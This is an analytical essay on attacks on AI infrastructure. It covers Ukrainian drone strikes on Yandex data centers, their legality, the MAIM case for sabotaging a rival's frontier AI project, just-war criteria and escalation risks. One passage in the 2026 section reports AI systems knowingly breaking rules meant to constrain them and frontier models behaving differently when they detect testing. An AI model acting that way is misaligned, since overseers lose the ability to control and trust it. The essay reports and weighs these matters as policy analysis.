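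The effects extended beyond Russia. DIESL found that public bodies and companies in Central Asia, Belarus and Moldova use Yandex for email or for the system that directs people to their websites. Moldova is not a party to the war, and an organization there that lost its email would have had no say in what else Yandex used its servers for.

DIESL also thinks that Russia has more to lose from this kind of warfare than Ukraine, which had already moved critical systems abroad. Western sanctions and Russia's policy of digital sovereignty have kept Russian systems at home, where drones can reach them. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media reported in *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad* that Russian companies began looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus after the October strikes.

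It is uncertain how much data the strikes destroyed. Yandex said in 2019 that it stores copies of its cloud storage files at several data centers, so most of those files may have survived. Customers who rented virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on Yandex's hardware, had to arrange their own backups, and some may have had none. Similarly, the Amazon customers in the Gulf who permanently lost data were those who had kept it in too few places.

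The length of the outages is also unclear. Yandex moved some work to other sites within a day, but on October 9 said it was very difficult to give a timeline for restoring the damaged equipment. Meduza points out that rebuilding in the same place may not make sense while Ukraine can attack again. Wildberries responded to the strikes on its large warehouses by spreading its goods over smaller ones, and Yandex could do the same with its servers. That would make each building a less valuable target but put more buildings at risk.

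### How much AI computing did Russia lose?

According to Reuters, the October strikes appeared to be aimed at Russia's AI ambitions. The case for this is strongest at Sasovo, which held two of Yandex's three supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov. Yandex uses them to train neural networks, including those behind its chatbot. In the November 2021 Top500 ranking of supercomputers, they scored 21.5 and 12.8 petaflops, together about two-thirds of the total for Yandex's three machines. Yandex has probably bought other chips since then.

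Nobody has published evidence that the fire destroyed either machine. On the evening of the strike, Yandex said it did not yet know whether the equipment could be restored. A supercomputer can survive in a building that has lost its power and cooling, but smoke or water can ruin chips that never caught fire. The 63 megawatts at Kaluga is the power the whole site was designed to use, for search and email as well as AI, and the strike disabled only some of the modules, so the figure doesn't measure how much AI computing was lost.

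The Associated Press' *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026) takes its title from a quotation that is hard to assess without these numbers. Russia was already far behind the United States and China. The Moscow Times reports that its AI industry was struggling to get enough chips and electricity before the strikes. Sanctions make burned chips hard to replace, so a loss that an American company could replace with a large order might set a Russian one back for much longer. But a long delay for Yandex's chatbot would not show that Russia's army had lost anything. If Ukraine's aim was to hold back Russian AI in general, the strikes would face the same legal objection as bombing a civilian laboratory because its research might someday be useful in war.

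### Retaliation and military use

Iran said that it was looking into support for its enemies, Russia claimed military use while joking about a detox, and Zelenskyy said that Ukraine was hitting back. Russia came closest to stating a legal ground for a particular strike, because its claim about military intelligence concerned how a site was actually used. But it offered no public proof, and it has a long record of false claims about its targets in Ukraine. Iran also referred to military use, but its wording suggested that it had not established any. Ukraine's explanation was the least relevant to the law, though many people will find it the most sympathetic.

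Retaliation alone can't make a data center a lawful target, because a Russian missile hitting one in Kyiv doesn't change what a Yandex server in Vladimir is used for. Ukraine had no violation to answer if the Russian strikes were lawful, and even if they were unlawful, it was still bound by the ban on reprisals against civilian objects.

A wish to retaliate doesn't make an otherwise lawful strike unlawful either. If Ukraine knew that the Vladimir site was running software that chose targets for Russian missiles, the site would have been a military objective even if Ukraine attacked it on October 11 partly out of anger about Kyiv. Zelenskyy could also have been explaining why Ukraine had expanded its campaign, while his commanders applied the normal test to each building. He said he couldn't give all the details, which is consistent with this.

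The argument that retaliation deters further attacks is harder to dismiss on practical grounds. If Russia learned that every strike on a Ukrainian data center would bring a larger one in return, it might stop, and civilians in both countries would be better off. There is little sign of this so far, as Russia announced further strikes on data centers on October 11, after Ukraine had hit Sasovo and Kaluga. The protocol's drafters also knew that reprisals were traditionally justified as a way to deter attacks on civilians, and they banned them anyway. Each side tends to see its own strike as a response to the other's, and the exchange harms people who did not start it.

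### The verdicts on Russia and Ukraine

Milanovic and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, examine both countries' justifications. According to a summary by the pro-Russian outlet ANNA News, they think the Ukrainian strikes may have violated the law of armed conflict because Ukraine had not shown that the data centers served a military purpose. The outlet overstated this finding in its headline by claiming that Ukraine was breaking international law.

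The more cautious finding is convincing. It is also consistent with Schmitt's analysis of Wildberries. According to the Lieber Institute, he wrote that an attacker must assess each target individually and count only military gains. Under these rules, Yandex's importance to Russia's economy and the Kremlin's embarrassment over the outages are not enough to justify a Ukrainian attack. The same rules apply to Russia's strikes on Ukrainian companies.

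Still, the lack of public proof doesn't show that a site was civilian. The legality of a commander's decision to attack depends on the information reasonably available at the time, which the commander generally doesn't have to publish. Ukraine may have intercepted messages showing that a Russian missile unit used one of these sites, and it could lose the source by releasing them. An outside lawyer can reasonably say that Ukraine hasn't justified the strikes, but would need to know what the commanders knew to say that the strikes were unlawful.

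This also lets governments use secrecy as an excuse to withhold information, although a useful disclosure need not reveal the source. Ukraine could say, for example, that a named site was processing drone footage for the Russian army, without explaining how it found out. Russia's claim about military intelligence was roughly of this kind, though it is hard to check without evidence. Amazon, Datagroup and Yandex could also help, since they presumably know much more about their customers than any outsider does. But a company that found it was serving an army would have good commercial reasons not to disclose it.

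### O'Brien's case for data centers as targets

The historian Phillips O'Brien takes a much more favorable view of the Yandex strikes in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (2026). He considers them some of the most interesting strikes in Ukraine's long-range campaign and thinks they almost certainly show what armies will consider an "effective and legitimate strategic target" from now on.

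O'Brien is probably right that other armies will copy the strikes, because a small number of cheap drones disrupted a large part of the Russian internet. Data centers are also big, fixed and hard to protect. Meduza notes that they can survive a power cut or a small fire but have proved defenseless against drones. Ukraine's strike at Sasovo also caused no reported deaths, which compares well with a strike on an office building in central Kyiv.

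The strikes' military effectiveness is less clear. O'Brien's evidence includes a Russian information campaign that played down the damage, which O'Brien takes as a sign that Moscow was worried. But Russia might say the same if the damage really was minor. Better evidence would be a drop in Russian missile launches or delays at an arms factory that used Yandex's cloud, but neither has been publicly documented.

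A prediction about what armies will consider legitimate doesn't establish what the law permits now. The law might eventually change if enough governments attacked commercial data centers and openly defended this as lawful, but Zelenskyy defended the strikes as a response to Russia, not as a right that every belligerent has. It would also be odd for Ukraine to welcome such a change, since a rule that made any economically important data center a lawful target would excuse much of what Russia had been doing in Kyiv since September.

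O'Brien expects data centers to be attacked in conflicts short of war as well, where showing that an army used the building would not be enough to justify force.

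## The argument for sabotaging a rival's frontier AI project

Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked data centers in wars they were already fighting. The best-known argument for attacking AI infrastructure in peacetime is the case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Current law almost certainly does not allow force against a training run alone. But governments can change or break the law, so it still matters whether the argument is strategically and ethically sound.

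### Four premises and a ladder

The argument depends on four premises:

1. A rival's superintelligence would threaten other states' survival, whether or not the rival could control it.
2. Other states could see it coming.
3. They could stop the project before it succeeded.
4. Knowing this, the rival would not make the attempt.

A rival that kept control of its AI could use superhuman AI scientists to develop new weapons, perhaps including ones that could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Other states could not rely on the rival's promise not to use them. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, who answered MAIM's critics in AI Frontiers in September 2025, doubt that American promises of peaceful intent would reassure Russia. If the rival lost control of its AI, its allies would be in as much danger as its enemies.

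Both dangers are supposed to be greatest during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. A small lead could then grow very quickly, and people would have little chance to check what the systems were building.

The threatened response escalates through five levels: spying on the project, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities and wider hostilities. A state would start near the lowest level and move up only if the rival continued, so the rival would have several chances to stop before a physical attack.

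### Will states do this, and should they?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states will behave this way and recommend that they make the arrangement more stable. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy criticized the paper for blurring these two claims. The prediction and the recommendation need different evidence. If China would rather bomb American data centers than accept American dominance, that doesn't make the bombing right. Someone could also believe that a reckless project ought to be stopped but doubt that any government would dare to stop it.

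Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* later estimated probabilities for the prediction. It assumes that the United States is ahead and gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, it gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American development by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%.

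These are one person's guesses, and they aren't fully independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. The second step counts only delays caused by attacks, so a threat that worked without being carried out would fail Delaney's test, even though it would be MAIM's greatest success. The estimate is most useful for showing how many conditions must be met.

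Besides being willing to threaten sabotage, Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss red lines, let others verify what they are doing, and avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that it looks like a drastic escalation. Each state would therefore knowingly leave some of its most valuable technology open to attack.

Whether forcing a slowdown is worth the risk of war depends on what one expects to happen otherwise. Delaney compares a nuclear war set off by sabotage, a joint slowdown forced by the threat of sabotage, and an uninterrupted American race to superintelligence. People will accept some risk of war if they think researchers need a long pause to make such systems reliably pursue their developers' goals, but not if they worry more about nuclear war or about sharing the future with the Chinese government.

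### How much a lead is worth

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the first state to build superintelligence would dominate the others. They estimated that China was then only about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal an American model. They also expected rivals to be able to protect enough of their nuclear weapons to retaliate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a similar argument by the political scientist James Fearon in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025). Fearon thinks that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the measures a nuclear power could take to keep its deterrent.

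The reply is that a lead measured in months tells us little once AI systems do the research. If automated research ran fifty times faster than human research, a six-month lead would be worth twenty-five years of progress at the old pace. This works as arithmetic, but research speed isn't the only limit. A state still has to manufacture and test a new weapon and train people to use it, and its rivals will be doing research too. A state that lost control of its AI during the recursion would not dominate anyone either, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the best humans at every cognitive task.)

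Dominance is therefore possible but far from certain. This may not matter for the prediction, because a government could attack out of a mistaken fear. But it is uncertain whether governments have this fear. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to these dangers as American ones, but Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. The moral case is harder to make than the prediction, because it requires the danger to be real.

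### Seeing it coming

A state that wants to sabotage a dangerous project has to know which projects are dangerous. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the things foreign governments can count most easily, such as chips and data centers, may be poor guides to progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. DeepSeek attributed much of this to better algorithms, which satellites can't detect.

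A government can misjudge a rival's AI progress in two ways. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a bid for superintelligence and attack an ordinary business. Or it might miss a new algorithm and do nothing while China pulled ahead. Arnold thinks the fear of missing an advance could make false alarms more dangerous. If each government believes that looking close to success will provoke the other to attack, each has a reason to strike first.

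Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for inspection and regular talks would reduce them. They are right on the first point, since two frightened governments that can't see into each other's laboratories will be dangerous under any policy. But a policy of preventive sabotage also requires officials to prepare attacks and to treat ambiguous evidence as a reason to launch them. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND warned in 2025 of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and that danger comes partly from the policy. Inspections might prevent it, but two governments that trusted each other enough to allow them would already have less need for threats of sabotage.

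The critics also argue that MAIM has no clear red line. Everyone can tell whether a country has launched a nuclear missile, but AI improves in small steps, so a developer could keep advancing without ever giving its rivals an obvious moment to act.

The reply proposes the recursion as a red line but says deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals have suggested that a severe enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how severe it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney mentions Russian aircraft near NATO's borders as another case in which a vague threat seems to work.

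These examples only partly support the reply. The victim of a blackout or a border crossing can usually tell that something has happened, even if it is hard to judge. A laboratory that gradually hands over its research to AI agents may not produce any such event, and outsiders may not even agree on how far it has got. David Abecassis, who wrote *Refining MAIM* (2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worries that a recursion could be over within days or weeks, too soon for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give it months or years. If they are right, governments would have time to act, but also to argue about whether the recursion had begun.

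### Stopping it, and for how long

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined rival. Developers can repair damaged facilities, move their work and spread it over more sites. Mazarr thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This may overstate what sabotage requires, since a state trying to delay one project would not have to destroy the whole industry. But the state would have to know where the project was and whether copies of the work existed elsewhere.

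Even a successful attack would not erase what developers know. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers pass today's frontier without very large data centers, so sabotage could slow progress but probably not stop it permanently. They also expect important projects to become more secure, perhaps with AI systems finding and fixing weaknesses. If missile strikes were the only option that still worked, the lower steps of the escalation ladder would no longer give states time to reconsider.

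Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM as a temporary measure that would give states some years to build something more dependable. They also argue that protecting a project against sabotage takes time and money that its developers would rather spend on research. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that a sabotaged project can recover, but it makes the value of sabotage depend on what people do with the delay. Two years of negotiation and safety research might be very valuable, but if the rival spent that time rebuilding in secret, with better defenses and a new grievance, everyone could end up worse off than before.

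### Would the threat deter?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, the RAND critics, object that the threat of sabotage gives a state no reason to stop racing if sabotage would only take away its program. In the table Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to illustrate the case for racing, each side gets 3 if both hold back, and a side that races alone gets 4. A racer that loses only its program to sabotage ends up roughly where it would have been by holding back, with 3. Racing therefore brings at least 3 and possibly 4, however likely the sabotage is.

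The threat works only if sabotage would leave the racer worse off than restraint, so the reply has to show that it would. For example, if a sabotaged racer ended up with 0, racing would be a bad bet once the chance of successful sabotage rose above one in four, though these numbers are arbitrary. Hendrycks and Khoja do point out that the racer has to pay for protection whether or not anyone attacks, and that it invites harsher measures if it ignores repeated warnings. Those measures probably matter more than the expense of protection, but they are also the most likely to start a war.

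Sabotage is also risky for the state that carries it out. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore decide that sabotage was too dangerous, and the United States might ignore the threat because it expected China to hold back. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They add that the United States did risk nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and that a government might take such a risk again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

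Much of this debate concerns the comparison with Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff that MAIM's name recalls. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including clear attribution and weapons that survive a first strike, and find most of them absent or doubtful in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of revenge for an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it can lead to one. In their view, a saboteur therefore doesn't need to survive a first strike or even be identified.

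They are right that the two threats differ, but the difference weakens the case for MAIM. As Mazarr points out, the Cold War stayed cold largely because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides staying ready to strike first. The point about attribution is also hard to reconcile with the reply's claim that early, limited sabotage can warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A rival that doesn't know who damaged its project, or takes the damage for an accident, won't get the warning.

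Some of the four premises are stronger than others. States can clearly harm one another's AI projects, and some governments may come to fear a rival's superintelligence enough to do so. There is much less reason to believe that they could pick the right moment, achieve a lasting delay and frighten a nuclear-armed rival into giving up.

### What the progress of 2026 changes

Most of these exchanges date from 2025, when a recursion was largely hypothetical. By October 2026 AI coding agents had become crucial to AI engineering, and Rendall and colleagues think this may already be the early stage of AI speeding up its own development. MAIM's critics can no longer dismiss the recursion as distant.

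But the same progress makes the recursion a worse red line. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish *fully* autonomous research from research in which AI helps people, but the leading developers are moving gradually from assistance towards full autonomy. If agents do most of the work and a few employees approve the results, a company can truthfully say that humans are in charge while a foreign intelligence service can reasonably conclude that they hardly are. A research program also becomes harder to monitor from abroad as software agents do more of the work, because the machines they run on look the same from outside whatever they are doing.

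The danger of losing control has also become less speculative. Rendall and colleagues write that AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them, and cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident that involved AI agents, OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Frontier models can also often detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. This evidence gives more reason to worry about a rival's project, but it also makes it harder to judge confidently what a particular model would do, since even its own developers may not get reliable results from their tests.

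Governments' actions so far don't fit the prediction well. The United States responded to China's progress and to alleged distillation with chip controls and advice on better safeguards, and there is no public evidence that either country has sabotaged the other's frontier projects. Covert sabotage might never become public, so this is weak evidence against the prediction. Still, Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, and the distillation dispute suggests one reason why no one has felt desperate. A country that can learn from its rival's models is less likely to fall hopelessly behind, so it has less reason to attack.

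### Just cause before anyone has attacked

Philosophers have long judged decisions to go to war by whether the state has a just cause and proper authority, whether war is the last resort and likely to succeed, and whether the expected good is proportionate to the harm. Covert sabotage may fall well short of war. Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the best-known modern account, later suggested that such limited force needs its own rules, somewhat more permissive than those for war. A brief interruption to a training run shouldn't have to meet the same standard as a missile strike. But a state that starts at the bottom of MAIM's escalation ladder is also threatening more severe attacks, so it must be able to justify those too.

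Hendrycks and Khoja say the just cause for sabotage is self-defense, since the state bidding for total dominance is the one doing the coercing. Walzer thinks the classic legal standard of imminence is too strict. He would allow a state to strike first if the other side has shown a manifest intent to injure, its preparations make that intent a real danger, and waiting would greatly increase the risk. His main example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed a waterway to Israeli ships.

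A large training run might satisfy the third condition, but it usually fails the first. President Trump's 2026 statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted by Rendall and colleagues, expressed an ambition to beat China, not a plan to attack it. Governments have always wanted to be stronger than their rivals, and Walzer doesn't count this as a threat in the relevant sense.

Walzer also discusses an eighteenth-century argument that comes close to MAIM. Writers then defended wars to preserve the balance of power because they thought the balance protected everyone's liberty, and that states would lose less by fighting early than by fighting a stronger enemy later. Walzer answers that states that accepted this reasoning would fight whenever power shifted, and that many of these wars would be pointless. His answer applies well to AI, where a new model can seem to shift the balance every few months.

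MAIM's defenders can say that superintelligence is different because the loser might never recover. If that were clearly true of a particular project, Walzer's answer would be weaker, because a rule against preventive war depends on there being another chance to resist. Walzer has allowed for some such cases. In 2002 he suggested that Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor could be defended although Iraq's threat was not imminent, because Israel could not reasonably have waited. But he opposed invading Iraq the following year, when inspections offered another way to deal with its weapons.

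In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argue that it can be right to use force against people who wrongfully impose a dire risk on others, even if no attack is imminent, much as the police may arrest conspirators before they act. This argument fits the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI better than the fear that it will use AI for conquest. A developer that knowingly took a serious risk of killing millions of foreigners without their consent would already be wronging them, whatever its intentions.

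The argument works only if the risk is both dire and wrongful. A developer that tested its system, shared the results and stopped when the tests went badly might impose some risk without wronging anyone, as a well-run nuclear power plant does. A developer that hid bad results and carried on would have a much weaker defense. A just cause for sabotage is therefore possible, but it would have to rest on evidence of how the particular project was being run, and the size of its data center would be very weak evidence of that.

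### Last resort, success and proportion

Force is a last resort when nothing less harmful has a reasonable chance of working, and a threatened state still has many alternatives. It can use export controls, negotiate or make itself harder to dominate. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, monitor those projects closely, stay roughly level in AI and prepare their societies to withstand accidents and attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons.

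Hendrycks and Khoja would object that wary rivals won't agree to stop on trust, so threats may be needed to get them to negotiate. This is a fair point about bargaining, but a threat can be useful before an attack is a last resort, and carrying it out at that stage would fail the last-resort test. The objection would be much stronger if a government had offered a verifiable halt on equal terms and its rival had refused. Resilience also has limits, because even extensive preparation might not protect a country from an uncontrolled superintelligence.

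Whether sabotage passes the test of likely success depends on the attacker's goal. Delaying a project by six months may be realistic, but preventing superintelligence probably isn't, for the reasons already given. To justify a delay, a government would therefore have to say what it expected to be different at the end of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extra time could help researchers develop better safety techniques, but states in a standoff might also train their AI systems to outmaneuver an enemy, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power. They can't tell which effect would be larger.

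Analysts judging whether sabotage is proportionate often wrongly assume that it would remove the whole danger. Suppose they think a rival's project has a 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and that an attack would delay it long enough for a year of safety work that reduced the chance to 4%. If the attack also created a 2% chance of nuclear war, and the two disasters were about equally bad, it would add two percentage points of risk to remove one. Nobody knows the real figures, and a government under pressure would be tempted to choose ones that supported the decision it had already made.

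More ordinary harms also count. MAIM's supporters recommend building data centers in remote places so that an attack would kill fewer people. This would help the staff and neighbors, but not a distant clinic that relied on a model running there. At the bottom of the escalation ladder, a few weeks' delay to a model that nobody yet uses could be proportionate to a fairly modest danger, but bombing a site that serves millions of people could not.

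### Who decides?

A national government is normally the proper authority for defending its own people. Preventive sabotage is harder to leave to one government, because the judgment behind it is so uncertain and a mistake would hurt people in other countries. Secrecy makes this worse, because the government's legislature, its allies and the victims can't easily question an operation it never admits to.

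Buchanan and Keohane propose making the attacker accountable. A government that wanted to use preventive force would have to present its evidence to others beforehand, normally at the Security Council. An impartial commission would check afterwards whether the threat had been real, and the government would face penalties if it had been wrong. The scheme looks unrealistic for a dispute between two permanent members of the Council, and publishing the evidence could warn the target. Even so, a government could show its evidence to a few states with no stake in the race and accept an inquiry later. A government that can't persuade even those states probably shouldn't trust its own judgment of the threat.

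In 2023, as MIRI recalls, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international agreement to halt frontier AI development, whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Under this proposal, many states would agree on the rule before anyone enforced it, but a country that never joined could still deny that the others had authority over it.

### A state that is racing too

The countries best able to sabotage a frontier AI project are mostly those with frontier projects of their own. If a rival's bid for superintelligence were a just cause for sabotage, both sides could therefore invoke it, as they could the legal claim of self-defense.

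The moral claim, like a plea of necessity, is also weaker if the racing state helped to create the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too, because they come to believe that holding back is too risky. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Chinese leaders reading that recommendation could reasonably have concluded that they needed a similar program.

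A government's earlier mistakes in the AI race don't cancel its citizens' claim to protection, because those citizens may have had no say in the race. If China were about to lose control of a superintelligence, Americans would not deserve to die because their own companies had been reckless. The mistakes can still make the government less credible and leave it owing something to those it harms.

The racing state's next step matters much more. If the United States disables China's leading project and continues its own, it reduces the danger of Chinese dominance but brings American dominance closer, and it does nothing about the risk that American developers will lose control of their own AI. American officials might say that a democracy would use superintelligence more responsibly. They could be right, but other governments would have no way to hold them to it, which is why states fear a rival's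 superintelligence in the first place.

A racing state must therefore at least offer a mutual halt to claim a just cause, and the offer would also help it plead necessity. It would be unreasonable to require the state to stop alone while the rival's project was still running. But once sabotage had removed the rival's lead, the state would have to halt its own comparable work and let outsiders verify this. Wildeford and Delaney observe that the United States may not want to give up a possible bid for dominance. If it keeps that option, it can't honestly defend sabotage as a way of preventing a bid for dominance.

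## How an attack on AI infrastructure could escalate

A government that sabotages a rival's AI project may want only a short delay, but the rival will decide how to respond. Schneider (2019), in *Thresholds in Cyberspace*, cites a common definition of escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold "considered significant by one or more of the participants". Under this definition, an attacker can escalate a conflict without realizing it, because only the rival needs to consider the threshold significant.

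### Blaming the wrong state

When a training cluster fails, the cause could be a foreign government, a criminal gang, an angry employee or a faulty cooling system. Even when the failure is clearly an attack, it is hard to identify the attacker quickly and confidently enough to support retaliation, as War on the Rocks points out. If the victim guesses wrong, the country it retaliates against will see an unprovoked attack and may hit back. A third country that was behind in the AI race might want this to happen, since it would gain if the two leaders damaged each other's projects.

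An experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, suggests that people readily guess who sponsored an attack when they haven't been told. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) told 245 cadets that an insurgent group had attacked American troops in Somalia, and named no sponsor. 58% guessed that a state was behind the group, including 44 cadets who picked Iran, 29 who picked China and 20 who picked Russia. The survey asked for their views of Iran before describing the attack, which may have led more of them to pick it, and an intelligence agency would have far more evidence than a few sentences. But a government that lost a training run during an AI race would have an obvious suspect, and might accuse it on less evidence than usual.

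### Mistaking a spy for a saboteur

Suppose technicians at an AI company find an intruder in the system that stores a model's weights. An intruder who can copy the weights may also be able to delete or corrupt them. The technicians can see what the intruder has done so far, but not what the intruder's government plans to do next.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence by sabotage, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Espionage is the first step on MAIM's escalation ladder, and it helps the saboteur choose targets. A government that took the proposal seriously would therefore have good reason to treat a foreign spy in its AI project as the start of an attack. It might then disable the intruder's systems or move the project to a military base, and the other side could easily read either response as hostile.

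The risk of escalation also depends on timing. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) studies a crisis between the United States and China, for example over Taiwan, because cyber capabilities are more likely to affect decisions about force in a crisis than in calmer times. The two countries spy on each other all the time. An intrusion that American officials would have handled with a quiet protest in March might look like preparation for war in August if Chinese ships were gathering near Taiwan.

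### Hitting more than the intended target

A state that attacks a data center to stop an AI training run may also disable an army's supply system that runs in the same building. The army would know that its system had stopped working, but not that the training run was the target. Delaney warns that the victim may see an attack on AI infrastructure as more escalatory than the attacker intended, because that infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power.

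An attack on AI infrastructure would be most dangerous if it affected nuclear command. Schneider's slides give cyber operations against nuclear command systems an "uncertain position" on the escalation ladder, so an attacker can't know how a rival would rank one. The danger would arise if officers lost an AI system that helped them interpret satellite warnings and didn't know why, even if their country didn't run its nuclear command on a commercial cloud. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a wargame in which one team gave lower-level commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under such orders, an unintended outage could start a nuclear war.

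Shared systems can also spread a conflict to other countries. UNIDIR points out that an army's computing may run in neutral countries, which gives its enemy a reason to strike far from the fighting. A strike on rented servers in Malaysia could draw in Malaysia and its defense partners.

### Civilian harm and pressure to retaliate

A government that would rather ignore an attack may be unable to if its citizens have died. *Warring from the virtual to the real*, a survey experiment by Kreps and Das, found that cyberattacks that killed Americans sharply raised Americans' support for retaliatory airstrikes. Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II* describes another experiment, in which support for harsher retaliation rose gradually, with no clear threshold, as people judged an attack more severe. Whether the attack had hit a business, a hospital or the military mattered less than how severe people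 thought it was. An attacker who chooses a company's data center over an army's therefore can't count on a mild public reaction.

Sukin and Hedgecock note that both governments can avoid provoking hawks at home by keeping quiet about an attack. This is feasible when a developer loses three weeks of work on an unfinished model, but much less so when a chatbot with millions of users goes down. An attack on a training cluster is therefore less likely to escalate through domestic pressure than an attack on a hosted model.

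### Acting early for fear of falling behind

A war can also begin without any mistake or accident. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) argues that because war is costly, there should always be some peaceful deal that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is that a rising state can't commit to honoring the deal once it is stronger.

In an example with invented numbers, two states divide something worth 1 each year. Each year counts for 90% as much as the one before, so all the years together are worth 10. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war now, but only a 20% chance from next year. Each side loses 1 if they fight, and the winner takes everything from then on.

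Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to the declining state. If it waits, the rising state will offer it next year only what it could get by fighting at the worse odds, which is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, or 0.9 in today's terms. The declining state therefore attacks, because waiting would get it only 1.9 even if the rising state gave up everything this year.

Both states would have been better off with a permanent 60–40 split, worth 6 to the declining state and 4 to the rising one, than with war, worth 5 and 3. But from next year the rising state could demand 90% and get it, and no court or police force can hold it to a promise to keep the 60–40 split. In general, Fearon shows that the declining state attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the harm war does to the declining state, and δ is the weight that state gives to next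 year relative to this year. War is more attractive to the declining state when it expects a large decline and when fighting would do it little harm.

In this model, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not a future attack. So a Chinese government might believe that today's American leaders had no wish to use superintelligence against it, and still worry about the terms that they or their successors could impose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly list preventive war among the dangers of racing to AGI. They think such a war is especially plausible if a country can't credibly commit in advance not to use AGI for domination.

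Fearon also suggests a solution, in which the rising state gives away or limits some of its new strength. In AI that could mean sharing access to the best models or accepting a cap on computing power. Delaney considers a more unusual commitment, in which the United States would build its models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to create a new AI without this safeguard. Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such a strict constraint, and Beijing would also need a way to verify that the safeguard was in place.

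The model fits AI sabotage imperfectly because, in the model, a war settles the dispute for good. Disabling a cluster might delay the rival for six months. The attacker's decline would then resume, and the rival would have a reason to take revenge.

Nuclear weapons are another reason for caution. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates that a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is at least (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where I is the cost of striking, D is the damage from nuclear war and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can use them. If π is close to zero, the prize has to be very large. A strike on a data center leaves the rival's nuclear weapons intact, so the attacker is relying on the rival's restraint. That may be a reasonable bet for a strike on one data center, but it becomes less reasonable with each further attack.

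The same work finds no comparable restraint in the AI race. In a nuclear standoff, waiting keeps both sides alive, but in the work's model of the AI race, a state that holds back does not reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, because its rival can go ahead anyway. Fear of a disaster therefore doesn't persuade either side to slow down.

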